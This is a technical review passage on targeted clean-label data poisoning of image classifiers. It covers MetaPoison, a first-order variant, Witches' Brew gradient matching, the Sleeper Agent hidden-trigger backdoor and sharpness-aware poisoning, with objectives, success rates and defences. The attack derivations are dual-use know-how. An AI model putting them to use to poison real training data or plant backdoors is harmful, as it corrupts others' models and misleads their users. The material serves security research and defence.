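MetaPoison needs second derivatives because it differentiates through gradient steps. Zheng and Li (2021), in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, presented at the networking conference INFOCOM, avoid them altogether. Their attack starts from the update that the attacker would like the learner to make:

$$\delta=-\alpha\,g_{\text{tgt}}$$

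where α is a small constant. Gradient descent is unlikely to make this update if it raises the training loss, so Zheng and Li require

$$L(P(S);\theta+\delta)\le L(P(S);\theta)$$

To first order, the left side minus the right is $-\alpha\,g_{\text{tgt}}^\top g_{\text{poi}}$. The condition therefore requires the inner product of the target gradient and the poison gradient to be at least zero. Zheng and Li call the condition necessary, which is true for a small step of plain gradient descent. It is far from sufficient, because many other updates also lower the training loss.

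Next they expand both sides in the change $d$ that the attacker makes to the images. They assume that θ already minimizes the loss on the unaltered training data, which reduces the condition to

$$d^\top\big[\nabla_x L(\theta+\delta)-\nabla_x L(\theta)\big]\le 0$$

Each gradient in the bracket measures how the training loss changes with the pixels. The attacker computes one at the current parameters and one at the desired parameters, then changes the images in the direction opposite to their difference. This needs no second derivatives.

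The proof that this approximates a second-order attack has two short parts. If the attacker moves the images by $\varepsilon M g_{\text{tgt}}$, with a small positive ε, the estimated target loss after one update changes by

$$-\beta\,\varepsilon\,\|M g_{\text{tgt}}\|^2$$

which can't be positive. Zheng and Li then show that, for small δ, the difference of the pixel gradients is about $M\delta=-\alpha M g_{\text{tgt}}$. The direction opposite to it is therefore approximately the second-order one. In the report's terms, the method is gradient alignment with a finite difference in place of the mixed derivative.

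The proof assumes plain gradient descent, a smooth loss, a small δ and parameters that stay fixed while the poison changes. It gives no bound on the error. The performance guarantee that Zheng and Li claim for the second-order attack covers only the estimated effect of one update, not the actual loss after that update or a model trained from scratch.

The second-order attack in the proof is also simpler than MetaPoison, because it differentiates through only one training step and has no factor $I-\beta H'$. Zheng and Li thus make two separate changes: they estimate $M$ numerically, which can be very accurate, and they leave out the curvature that affects the second step.

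According to Zheng and Li, MetaPoison's code ignores the poison's direct effect on the second update but still differentiates through θ′. That would leave only the term $-\beta M(I-\beta H')g''$. But Zheng and Li's formula also omits the Hessian factor $(I-\beta H')$, which contradicts their description.

### Speed and success against MetaPoison

Zheng and Li timed one round of adjusting the poison on one surrogate model, using a single graphics processor:

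| Network | Poisoned images | MetaPoison | Zheng and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 50 | 13.5 s | 9.3 s |
| ConvNet | 500 | 25.4 s | 16.0 s |
| VGG-13 | 50 | 35.5 s | 22.3 s |
| VGG-13 | 500 | 71.7 s | 36.4 s |
| ResNet-20 | 50 | 48.6 s | 30.1 s |
| ResNet-20 | 500 | 95.4 s | 48.1 s |

The first-order method was between 1.45 and 2 times as fast per round, with the largest gains on the bigger networks and the larger poison sets. Zheng and Li don't report how long each attack takes to reach a given success rate.

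At a 1% budget and with matching architectures, the attack succeeded in 88 of 90 trials (97.8%). With different architectures, it succeeded in about 80%. On network traffic, with packets converted into small grey images, the attack changed the predictions for an average of 8.3 to 10 of the 10 target packets in each class across ten retrained models.

Zheng and Li state that their attack reaches a success rate comparable to MetaPoison's, but they report no results from running both under the same conditions. The newer attack's published rates look better, but the set-ups differ in several ways. Zheng and Li used eight surrogates instead of 24, set a tighter limit on color changes, and tested three target images per architecture instead of ten. Three is a small sample when some targets are much easier to attack than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025)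 tries to measure this difference in difficulty.

The most serious difference is that Zheng and Li added a watermark, blending 10% of the target image into every poisoned image before optimizing the poison. This can change a pixel by up to 25 on a scale of 0 to 255, about three times MetaPoison's limit of 8 for additive changes. It also puts the target's features into images that carry the chosen label, which should help the attack whatever gradient the attacker uses.

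Zheng and Li left the watermark out of one test, in which the attacker poisons airplanes so that the model misclassifies another airplane. The attack still succeeded in 96.7% of trials, but they counted any wrong label as a success and had doubled the pixel limit to 16. MetaPoison succeeded in 95% of trials on a similar task, with a 10% poison budget.

These experiments can't show how much dropping second derivatives weakens the attack, because the ensemble size, the watermark and the limits on the images all changed along with the gradient. Zheng and Li estimate that eight surrogates with their method usually take as long as four with MetaPoison. Success in MetaPoison's ablation rose with the number of surrogates, so a less accurate gradient could produce stronger poison for the same computing time.

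Neither paper includes a test that separates the effects. Such a test would use the same targets, image limits and surrogates throughout and change only the gradient, comparing the finite difference, the exact one-step derivative and the two-step derivative with its Hessian factor. Running it once with equal numbers of rounds and once with equal computing time would separate the effect of the gradient's accuracy from that of the time it takes to compute.

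## Witches' Brew: aligning gradients at one fixed model

*Witches' Brew*, by Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, describes a targeted, clean-label attack on networks trained from scratch, as *MetaPoison* does. The attack uses one surrogate and no unrolled training steps, whereas the ablations in *MetaPoison* suggest that an attacker needs a large ensemble of surrogates and at least two unrolled steps. When the researchers compared the two attacks, the one in *Witches' Brew* succeeded more often.

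### The objective

Adding the target image with the wrong label would reproduce the target gradient at every set of parameters. A clean-label attacker can't mislabel images, but can alter images from the chosen class so that their gradients approximate the target gradient.

Let $g_{\text{tgt}}(\theta)$ be the target gradient and $g_{\text{poi}}(\theta)$ the sum of the poisoned images' gradients. Ideally, the average poison gradient would equal the target gradient at every θ that the victim passes through. The researchers consider this infeasible because gradient lengths vary dramatically during training. They match only the direction, and only at the parameters $\theta_s$ of one surrogate trained on clean data:

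$$\min_P\; 1-\frac{g_{\text{tgt}}(\theta_s)^\top g_{\text{poi}}(\theta_s)}{\|g_{\text{tgt}}(\theta_s)\|\,\|g_{\text{poi}}(\theta_s)\|}$$

The objective is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The surrogate never changes, and the calculation leaves out the clean images, which are usually 99% or more of the training set.

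Because the objective uses the sum, the individual images don't all have to align well, and most contribute little. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, searched a set of 500 poisoned images for the smallest subset that still made the attack succeed. When the victim trained from scratch, about 8% of the images were enough. Their explanation is that small pixel changes can bring only a few images' gradients close to a target gradient with so many dimensions.

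### Direction or distance

The attacker could instead minimize the squared distance between the target gradient and the average poison gradient $\bar g_{\text{poi}}$, which expands to

$$\|g_{\text{tgt}}\|^2-2\,g_{\text{tgt}}^\top\bar g_{\text{poi}}+\|\bar g_{\text{poi}}\|^2$$

The first term is constant. The second rewards a large inner product, and the third penalizes length, so the poison gradient needs the right length as well as direction. But the right length at the surrogate's parameters will be wrong for much of the victim's training. On a ResNet-18, the attack succeeded in 91.25% of trials with cosine similarity and 61.25% with squared distance.

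In very narrow networks, though, squared distance worked better than cosine similarity: specifically, in versions of ResNet-18 with fewer than 16 channels in the first layer (the standard version has 64). Only cosine similarity became more successful as width increased. The researchers suggest that it makes use of the wider networks' greater capacity, but they don't test this. In a follow-up, *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) used squared distance against victims who retrained only a network's last layer, and succeeded in 95% of 20 trials.

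### When training on poison lowers the target loss

*Witches' Brew* includes a proposition about why alignment should work. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the whole training loss at step $k$, from clean and poisoned images together, and let $\gamma_k$ be the angle between it and the target gradient. If the target loss has curvature of at most Λ, then one step of gradient descent gives

$$L_{\text{tgt}}(\theta_{k+1})\le L_{\text{tgt}}(\theta_k)-\beta_k\,\|g_{\text{tgt}}\|\,\|g_k\|\cos\gamma_k+\tfrac12\Lambda\beta_k^2\,\|g_k\|^2$$

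The middle term is the first-order gain from alignment, and the last is the most that curvature can take back. The gain is larger if the angle is below 90 degrees and the learning rate is small enough. It suffices that

$$\beta_k\Lambda<\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|g_{\text{tgt}}\|}{\|g_k\|}$$

(The paper inverts the ratio of lengths in its statement of the proposition but gives it correctly in the proof.) If the gradient of the training loss is aligned with the target gradient, a victim who takes small enough steps on the training loss will lower the target loss too.

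The proposition also states that if the cosine stays above some positive number from some step onwards, the target gradient shrinks to zero. This needs a further condition, because if the learning rate falls too quickly, the victim's training can stall while the target gradient is still nonzero, even with perfect alignment. A zero gradient also doesn't guarantee a low loss, since the victim may have reached a poor local minimum.

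The larger difficulty is that the attacker optimizes something other than what the proposition assumes. The proposition concerns the gradient of all the training data, but the attacker aligns only the poisoned part. With 1% poison, the whole gradient is aligned with the target gradient only if

$$g_{\text{tgt}}^\top\,\bar g_{\text{poi}}>-99\;g_{\text{tgt}}^\top\,\bar g_{\text{clean}}$$

where $\bar g_{\text{clean}}$ is the average gradient of the clean images. When the clean images push towards the correct label, each poisoned image has to push the other way 99 times as hard on average. Whether it does depends on the lengths of the gradients, which cosine similarity ignores.

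### Whether the alignment lasts

The proposition also requires alignment along the victim's whole path, or at least from some point onwards. The attacker arranges it only at a single point, which the victim will probably never visit. A model with one parameter shows how this can fail. Suppose the target loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and the loss on the poisoned data is $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$. At $\theta=0$ the gradients are −1 and −2, so their cosine is 1. Training on the poison from there increases θ, and the target loss falls until θ reaches 1. After that the cosine is −1 and every step raises the target loss. Training ends at $\theta=2$, where the target loss is 0.5, the same as at $\theta=0$.

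Witches' Brew reports the cosine between the target gradient and each batch's gradient, averaged over each pass through the data, for one ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data and another trained on clean data. Early in training, both averages were positive. The average stayed positive to the end in the poisoned network but turned negative in the clean one, which means that normal training was then raising the loss on the wrong label.

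This is good evidence that alignment at one point can carry over to others, but it doesn't show that the proposition's condition holds. A positive average can include many steps with negative alignment. With 1% poison and batches of 128 images, about 28% of batches contain no poisoned image. The victim also trains with momentum and random batches, whereas the proposition covers plain gradient descent on the full dataset.

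*Witches' Brew* cites as theoretical support a finding by Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that attacks transfer better when the surrogate's gradients are aligned with the victim's. That finding is about agreement between two models. It doesn't directly imply that the poison and target gradients will agree at each of the victim's successive parameters, which the attack needs.

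The choice of surrogate also matters more when the attacker must make smaller changes to each pixel. A surrogate trained for only 20 epochs could be good enough with a pixel limit of 16/255, but with a limit of 8/255, the attack succeeded more often when the surrogate had trained for longer.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The researchers drew ten random cases, each with its own target image, wrong label and set of images to alter. They made one poisoned dataset for each case and trained eight networks on it from scratch, for 80 victim networks in all. An attack counted as successful only if the victim network gave the target the chosen wrong label. The researchers had tuned their method on different random cases, which guards against inflated results.

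The next table compares four attacks with 1% of the training data poisoned. Poison Frogs is the feature-collision attack that failed against MetaPoison's victims. Bullseye Polytope is a later version that surrounds the target with poisoned images in feature space. The pixel limit was 32/255 for the ConvNet and 16/255 for the ResNet-18, with one exception discussed below.

| Victim | Gradient matching | Bullseye Polytope | Poison Frogs | MetaPoison |
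|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 86.25% | 78.75% | 52.50% | 35.00% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 3.75% | 1.25% | 42.50% |

The first three columns are a fair test of the objective because the attacks differ only in that respect. Matching features works almost as well as matching gradients on the shallow ConvNet but almost never works on the deeper network. Gradient matching also left the victims' accuracy on other images within about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of normal, so a defender who checks overall accuracy would notice nothing.

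The comparison with MetaPoison is less controlled. The researchers ran its original code, which was tuned for a pixel limit of 8/255 combined with a small change of color. MetaPoison did badly on the ConvNet at the looser limit of 32/255, so they report its result at 16/255 instead. They also trained the victim models on randomly cropped and flipped images, an option that is off by default in MetaPoison.

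In a second comparison, Geiping and colleagues used ready-made poisoned datasets that MetaPoison's developers had published. Against ResNet-18, these succeeded 69.5% of the time and gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time. The conditions again differed. MetaPoison had the tighter pixel limit, but its victim models were trained without cropping or flipping the images. Gradient matching had the higher success rate in both comparisons, by about 48 percentage points in the first and 20 in the second.

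As with MetaPoison, ten cases give only a rough average. Xu, Zhang and colleagues ran gradient matching 900 times for *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, once for each of nine wrong labels on 100 airplane images, with eight victims each. Average success was 78.94%. The attack succeeded against all eight victims in 58.67% of the cases, but in 17.44% it worked less than 40% of the time. With that spread, the average of ten random cases has a standard error of roughly nine percentage points.

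The hard targets were often images that clean networks classify correctly throughout training. For some classes, the attack's average success rate against such images was as low as 47.28%.

An attacker with several targets has to align one set of images with several different gradients. At a fixed poison budget of 1%, the success rate per target fell from 90% with one target to 65% with two and 36.25% with four. Raising the budget helped only partly, since the rate was 18% with 16 targets and a 4% budget.

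### When the surrogate and the victim differ

Random cropping and flipping, known as data augmentation, is a standard way to improve image classifiers. It also means that the victim computes its gradients on shifted and mirrored versions of the poisoned images. The researchers measured how much this matters on a ResNet-18 with a single surrogate:

| Attacker allows for augmentation | Victim augments | Success |
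|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% |
| No | Yes | 32.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 91.25% |

When neither the attacker nor the victim augmented their data, the attack succeeded against every victim. When only the victim did (second row), the success rate fell by more than two thirds, even though the networks had the same architecture. The attacker recovered most of that loss by also applying random crops and flips and differentiating through them. Witches' Brew reports that this can replace an ensemble of eight surrogates without extra computation.

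A different architecture is a bigger mismatch. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, set up a common benchmark because earlier papers had tested their attacks under conditions too different to compare. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker may alter 500 images by up to 8/255 per pixel and has access to a ResNet-18. The score is the average success over 100 random trials on each of three architectures. *Witches' Brew* reports these results:

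| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.00% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

The four older attacks listed alongside averaged between 0.67% and 2.67%. The benchmark has no entry for MetaPoison. Halving the pixel limit and using a wider range of targets probably explain much of the drop from 90% to 45% on ResNet-18.

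Adding more surrogates of the same architecture did not improve transfer to VGG11. The mixed ensemble did improve it, but that ensemble included VGG11 surrogates, so its score is little evidence of how well the attack transfers to architectures the attacker hasn't anticipated.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran the attack themselves with one surrogate and got 45%, 25% and 8%, an average of 26%. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes, they got 32% for gradient matching and 44% for Bullseye Polytope. That test had only 25 trials, too few to show that either attack is better.

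### ImageNet and Google's service

The attack needs only one trained network and the images to be altered, so an attacker can use a pretrained model from the internet. This made it practical to poison ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers altered 0.05% of the images by at most 8/255 per pixel and trained one ResNet-18 from scratch for each of ten cases. The attack succeeded in eight of them.

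The attack also worked when the victim trained on only part of the data. On ImageNet, it succeeded in all five runs after the researchers randomly removed half of the training images, both clean and poisoned, and in three of five after they removed 70%.

Witches' Brew also tests its poison on Google's Cloud AutoML, the same service that MetaPoison attacked. Five models trained on a version of ImageNet with 0.1% of the images poisoned all ranked the chosen wrong label among their top five predictions, but only one ranked it first. The test used a single target and a pixel limit of 32/255, four times the limit in the strictest ImageNet tests. It shows that the poison has some effect on an unknown system but can't give a reliable success rate.

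### Why a cheaper objective can do better

*Witches' Brew* puts MetaPoison's computation at about 8,900 epochs, or passes through the training data. Each round of adjusting the poison involves three updates, two unrolled and one on clean data, and the paper counts each as a full epoch because the update covers the whole dataset in batches. Differentiating doubles the work. With 60 rounds and 24 surrogates, this comes to

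$$3\times2\times60\times24=8{,}640$$

The surrogates' initial training adds $0+1+\dots+23=276$ epochs. The paper gives this sum as 253, so its total of 8,893 should be 8,916. The figure of 5,760 passes in *MetaPoison* is lower because it excludes the clean updates and the initial training.

Witches' Brew estimates that optimizing the poison by gradient matching takes on the order of one epoch, once the attacker has a surrogate. The experiments needed more computation because the researchers repeated the optimization from several random starting points and kept the best result. Including these repeats and the surrogate's training, the total is roughly a hundredth of MetaPoison's. For ImageNet, the paper gives a time of less than four hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 days for MetaPoison.

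Witches' Brew did better than MetaPoison despite using a cruder approximation. MetaPoison's extra accuracy comes from looking two steps ahead instead of one, which helps little in predicting the victim's whole training run, since a victim that trains for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 makes about 15,600 updates.

The objective takes little computation, leaving time for other things such as more random starts, which raised the success rate. Including augmentation in the attack probably mattered even more. Without it, gradient matching succeeded in only 32.5% of trials against ResNet-18 victims that augmented their data. MetaPoison, which also leaves augmentation out of its calculation by default, succeeded in 42.5% with the same kind of network, budget and pixel limit. Both figures have large errors, but they are not evidence that the gradient-matching objective alone is better than MetaPoison's. Most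 of the advantage may come from modelling how the victim processes its images.

The choice of loss may also matter. MetaPoison uses a loss based on the gap between class scores. When this loss replaced the usual one in gradient matching, the success rate fell from 91.25% to 77.5%, though with ten cases the difference could be partly chance.

The papers' results still conflict on whether a single surrogate is enough. *MetaPoison* found poison made on one surrogate ineffective, while gradient matching with one surrogate fooled every victim when neither the attacker nor the victim used data augmentation. The attacks differ in their objective, loss, pixel limits and surrogate training, which is partial in *MetaPoison* and complete in gradient matching. Nobody has varied these separately, so it isn't clear which of them removes the need for an ensemble.

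### Filtering the data

Many defences remove training images whose internal features look unusual for their class. This approach is suited to detecting feature-collision attacks like Poison Frogs. Gradient matching doesn't need unusual features, and the features of its poisoned images were spread out much like those of clean images.

The researchers tested a filter of this kind on CIFAR-10 with 4% of the data poisoned, or 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one class. The averages are from six runs:

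| Share of the class removed | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Poisoned images removed by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 252 | 200 |
| 20% | 467 | 533 | 400 |

The filter was only slightly better than chance. It discarded about one clean image for every poisoned one and left more than three quarters of the poison in place. The paper doesn't give the victims' accuracy after filtering.

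Filters do much better against attacks that rely on features. Geiping and colleagues tested several against Bullseye Polytope, with victims who retrained only the last layer. Without a defense, the attack always succeeded and the model's accuracy was 91.97%. Spectral signatures and activation clustering stopped every attack and left accuracy at 92.09% and 91.34%, respectively. A third filter, which compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbors, let 75% of attacks through.

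To defend against gradient matching, Yang and colleagues look for unusual gradients instead of unusual features. The few poisoned images that make the attack work start with different gradients, which move towards the target gradient by different paths. After a few epochs, these gradients resemble neither one another nor those of the rest of their class. The defence, called EPIC, repeatedly picks representative examples of each class by gradient, assigns every other image to the nearest representative, and drops any representative with no other images assigned to it.

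Yang and colleagues report that this greatly reduces the success of gradient matching while lowering accuracy only slightly. Simpler rules, which drop the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, removed more clean data and missed many of the effective poisoned images.

### Noise and training on poison

Differentially private training limits how much any one example can influence the model, usually by clipping each example's gradient and adding random noise to the result. *Witches' Brew* tested this defense by raising the noise while keeping the clipping limit fixed. Enough noise to bring the attack's success below 15% also lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 20 percentage points. The paper also found that an attacker who knows the noise level can make poison that is more robust to the noise.

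Witches' Brew clips the gradient of each whole batch when it tests noise as a defence. This takes less compute than clipping each example's gradient but gives a weaker guarantee, because a single poisoned image with a large gradient can still dominate the batch. The test therefore shows that adding noise lowers the model's accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much protection full differential privacy would give.

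The follow-up proposes a defence that uses the attack during training. For each batch, the learner picks some images as stand-in targets and makes poison against them with a few rounds of gradient matching. It then trains on the whole batch with the correct labels. The learner has an advantage over a real attacker because it can compute the gradients on the current model instead of a surrogate.

Geiping and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it and trained a surrogate with it. None of the 20 attacks succeeded, whereas 90% did against an undefended network. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.01% to 88.32%, a much smaller loss than with heavy noise, but the run took over four hours instead of 16 minutes. Yang and colleagues report that EPIC is 6.9 times as fast as this defence, with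 similar accuracy and a similarly low attack success rate.

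## Keeping gradients aligned as the victim's model changes

Gradient matching aligns gradients on one surrogate model, at one set of parameters and for one target image, and all three can differ from the victim's. The victim's model may have other starting weights or another architecture. Its parameters change during training, so gradients that agree at one stage may disagree later. The target may also look different from the attacker's photograph, for instance if the attacker had a picture of a car from the front and the model is given one from the side.

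Let $\theta_s$ be the surrogate's parameters and $x_0$ the attacker's photograph. The attacker aligns $g_{\text{poi}}(\theta_s)$ with $g_{\text{tgt}}(\theta_s;x_0)$. But the attack depends on how well $g_{\text{poi}}(\theta_k)$ agrees with $g_{\text{tgt}}(\theta_k;x)$ at each of the victim's steps $k$, where $x$ is the image the model eventually receives. Correcting one of these mismatches may not reduce the others.

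### Retraining the surrogate on the poison

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl et al., 2022) uses gradient matching to plant a backdoor. For example, the attacker might want a model that recognizes dogs correctly but calls a dog a cat whenever the picture contains a small colorful patch. A conventional backdoor attack puts the patch in the training data. In *Sleeper Agent*, the attacker makes only slight changes to correctly labeled pictures of cats, without adding the patch to the training data.

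The target gradient is an average over $K$ pictures of dogs with the patch $p$ added:

$$g_{\text{tgt}}(\theta)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta L(x_i+p,\;y_{\text{chosen}};\theta)$$

The average is there because the backdoor has to work on pictures of dogs that the attacker has never seen.

The simplest version of the attack uses a surrogate trained on clean data, as in *Witches' Brew*. But the victim will train on poisoned data, so its final parameters θ* in the bilevel problem depend on the poison. Souri and colleagues therefore retrain the surrogate on the current poisoned dataset several times while making the poison, and each time continue optimizing the poison with the new parameters.

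Retraining updates θ* for the current poison but does not give its derivative with respect to the poisoned images. Between retrainings, the attacker still treats the parameters as fixed when changing the images. Calculating the derivative would require implicit differentiation or unrolling the training steps.

The one-parameter example from the discussion of *Witches' Brew* shows why a new parameter value alone can help. With a target loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and a poison loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$, the gradients point in the same direction at $\theta=0$, so an attacker whose surrogate stays there sees no problem. A surrogate retrained on this poison would end up near 2. At 1.9, for example, the target gradient is 0.9 and the poison gradient is −0.1, so the attacker can see that the poison pushes too far and correct it.

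Souri and colleagues also choose to poison the images with the longest gradients on the surrogate. Cosine similarity ignores gradient length, so this choice gives the attacker some influence that matching directions alone does not. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes gradient length as one of several measures of "hard" examples, alongside the loss and how often the model forgets an example during training.

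The next table shows the effect of each change on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, a pixel limit of 16/255 and ResNet-18 for both surrogate and victim. Success is the share of patched images that the victim assigns to the chosen class.

| Version of the attack | Success |
|---|---|
| Neither retraining nor selection | 33.95% |
| Retraining only | 59.42% |
| Selection only | 63.49% |
| Both | 85.27% |

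Retraining raised the attack's success rate by 25 percentage points without selection and 22 with it. Selection raised it by 30 points without retraining and 26 with it, so the two gains are nearly independent. The standard errors are about five or six points because some pairs of classes are much easier to attack than others. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, retraining twice doubled the success rate from 22% to 44%.

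*Sleeper Agent* also measures alignment directly, by tracking the cosine similarity between the poison gradient and the target gradient through the victim's training. The similarity was much higher for the full attack than for the version without retraining or selection. Because that comparison varies both together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The gains from retraining level off. Success was 70.66% with two retrainings, 85.27% with four and 86.48% with eight. Each retraining takes 40 passes through CIFAR-10, so an attacker who retrains four times trains the surrogate for 200 passes. Without retraining, the surrogate needs 40 passes, and the victim trains for 80. On ImageNet each retraining takes 80 passes, which removes much of the advantage of starting from a downloaded model.

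### More models or a more realistic model

Retraining may help both because the surrogate trains on the poison and because the attacker gets several sets of parameters to align at. A control that retrained on clean data would separate these effects, but Souri and colleagues don't report one. The nearest comparison is an ensemble of four clean surrogates, which needs 160 passes of training. It succeeded 74.81% of the time, about ten points less than one surrogate retrained four times. This suggests that training on the poison matters, although the difference is only about one and a half standard errors. An early version of *MetaPoison* reported the opposite, that surrogates trained on clean data worked better.

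When the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's, variety among surrogates seems to matter more than retraining. Poison from a single retrained ResNet-18 succeeded 29.10% of the time against MobileNetV2 and 31.96% against VGG11. Ensembles of four surrogates that were not retrained and did not include the victim's architecture raised these rates to 42.40% and 55.28%. Retraining helps the surrogate better model how the poison affects a ResNet-18, but the poison may affect a VGG11 differently.

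Souri and colleagues report that defences either leave the backdoor working or lower accuracy too much. Differentially private training reduced the attack's success rate to 13.14%, but also reduced accuracy from about 92% to 70%. The spectral signatures filter is a partial exception, since it cut the success rate from 85.27% to 37.17% and left accuracy at 89.94%.

The attack also needs a reasonable number of poisoned images. With 50 instead of 500, it succeeded 24.71% of the time. When Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Checkerboard* with only 20 images and pixel changes of at most 10/255, it succeeded 0.70% of the time. Their own attack adds a faint checkerboard pattern to 20 images and later uses the same pattern as the trigger. It succeeded 95.72% of the time and took less than a tenth of a second to prepare, whereas methods that rely on surrogates or heavy optimization generally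 took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds.

This comparison is uneven because the checkerboard attacker, unlike Sleeper Agent's, puts the trigger into the training data. The victim can then learn the association by ordinary training, so the attacker doesn't need to predict gradients.

### Aligning for the worst nearby model

Retraining gives the attacker one model that fits the poisoned data, but the victim may arrive at another. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, start from this ambiguity. They consider every model whose loss on the poisoned training set is below some threshold τ, and look for the poison that does best on the least favorable of them:

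$$\min_P\;\max_{\theta:\,L(P(S_{\text{train}});\theta)\le\tau}\;L_{\text{tgt}}(\theta)$$

Nobody can search all such models, so He and colleagues search a small ball around one trained model instead:

$$\min_P\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\;L_{\text{tgt}}(\theta^*+v)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta L(P(S_{\text{train}});\theta)$$

The name comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that uses the same inner maximum to find flat regions of the loss.

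A first-order expansion solves the inner problem. The target loss changes by about $g_{\text{tgt}}^\top v$, so the worst shift of length ρ points along the target gradient:

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{g_{\text{tgt}}}{\|g_{\text{tgt}}\|}$$

(The formula printed in the paper multiplies by the length where it should divide.) The attacker shifts the surrogate by $\hat v$, computes the target gradient there, and aligns the poison gradient with that one. Expanding once more shows what has changed:

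$$g_{\text{tgt}}(\theta^*+\hat v)\approx g_{\text{tgt}}+\rho\,\frac{H_{\text{tgt}}\,g_{\text{tgt}}}{\|g_{\text{tgt}}\|}$$

where $H_{\text{tgt}}$ is the Hessian of the target loss. The new direction gives extra weight to steep directions, in which a small difference between surrogate and victim would weaken the attack most. If the target loss is the valley $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+10\,\theta_2^2)$ and the surrogate is at $(1,\,0.05)$, a shift of length 0.05 changes the target gradient from $(1,\,0.5)$ to about $(1.04,\,0.72)$.

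Finding the shifted gradient takes very little computation in the targeted attack, because the surrogate stays fixed and the attacker only has to do it once, before adjusting any images. But fixing the surrogate also departs from the objective, in which θ* is a model trained on the poisoned data, because the targeted attack searches around a model trained on clean data. Only the backdoor version, which builds on Sleeper Agent, retrains the surrogate.

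He and colleagues compared the targeted attack with plain gradient matching on ResNet-18, with 1% of the training images poisoned:

| Dataset and pixel limit | Gradient matching | Sharpness-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 72.9% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.4% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 62.1% | 86.8% |
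| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 11.3% | 31.6% |

Some of these gains are less than two standard errors, but success also rose in the same six settings when the budget was 0.2%, so the improvement is probably real. Adding the shift to Sleeper Agent raised its success on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 98.1% at a pixel limit of 16/255, and from 31.5% to 49.3% at 8/255.

### How far the neighborhood reaches

It is less clear that the improvement comes from covering the many models a victim might reach, because the ball has a radius of only 0.05. At a learning rate of 0.1, a single update with a gradient of length 0.5 moves the parameters that far, and networks trained from different random weights normally end up much further apart. The attacker can't simply widen the ball either, because success fell from 82.1% at a radius of 0.1 to 69.3% at 0.5, slightly below plain gradient matching.

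The results on other architectures support the same conclusion. With poison made on ResNet-18, the sharpness-aware version raised success from 73.1% to 80.1% against ResNet-18, from 68.5% to 75.2% against MobileNetV2 and from 42.9% to 47.6% against VGG11, but the gap between ResNet-18 and VGG11 widened slightly, from 30.2 to 32.5 points. An ensemble of eight surrogates still helped, raising success from 80.0% to 87.1%, while the running time grew from 157 to 1,562 seconds.

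Later stages of training also remain a problem. He et al. trained victims for 160 passes instead of the 40 in *Witches' Brew*, and they say this is why plain gradient matching did worse than originally reported. Both plain gradient matching and the sharpness-aware version became slightly less successful as training went on, though the sharpness-aware version was more successful throughout.

The same idea produced a different pattern in recommender systems, which attackers can poison by registering fake users. Xie, Yang and colleagues (*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, 2026) used one surrogate model to make fake profiles, then tested them on several kinds of recommender. On a dataset of film ratings, adding the worst-nearby-model step to an existing attack raised the rate at which real users saw a promoted item by 5% on the surrogate's own model type and by 15 to 31% on four others. The step added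 one backward pass to each round of adjusting the profiles.

Xie and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on the same data end up close together, because they all represent users and items as lists of numbers in a common space. If the victim lies within the ball around the surrogate, a Taylor bound limits how much worse the attack can perform on the victim than on the surrogate. They assume this closeness and don't measure it, but the assumption is more natural for these models than for a ResNet and a VGG, whose parameters don't correspond.

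### Other photographs of the same object

All of these targeted attacks assume that the model will receive the exact image the attacker used. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*. They used 20 cars, each photographed about 100 times through a full rotation. When the attacker had only one photograph, ordinary gradient matching worked mainly on views from similar angles.

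In the main experiments, the attacker had ten views of a car and aligned the poison's gradient with the average gradient of those views. Chen and colleagues then tested the victim on the remaining views. Random crops and flips of the known photographs lowered the attack's success, so they could not replace real views.

Their correction is to match the length of the target gradient as well as its direction, by minimizing the product

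$$\|g_{\text{poi}}-g_{\text{tgt}}\|^2\,\big(1-\cos(g_{\text{poi}},g_{\text{tgt}})\big)$$

The table gives success on views the attacker didn't have. The surrogate and victim share an architecture. The last row uses a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Victim | Cosine only | Squared distance only | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 30.38% | 75.43% | 76.48% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 75.15% | 77.30% | 84.44% |
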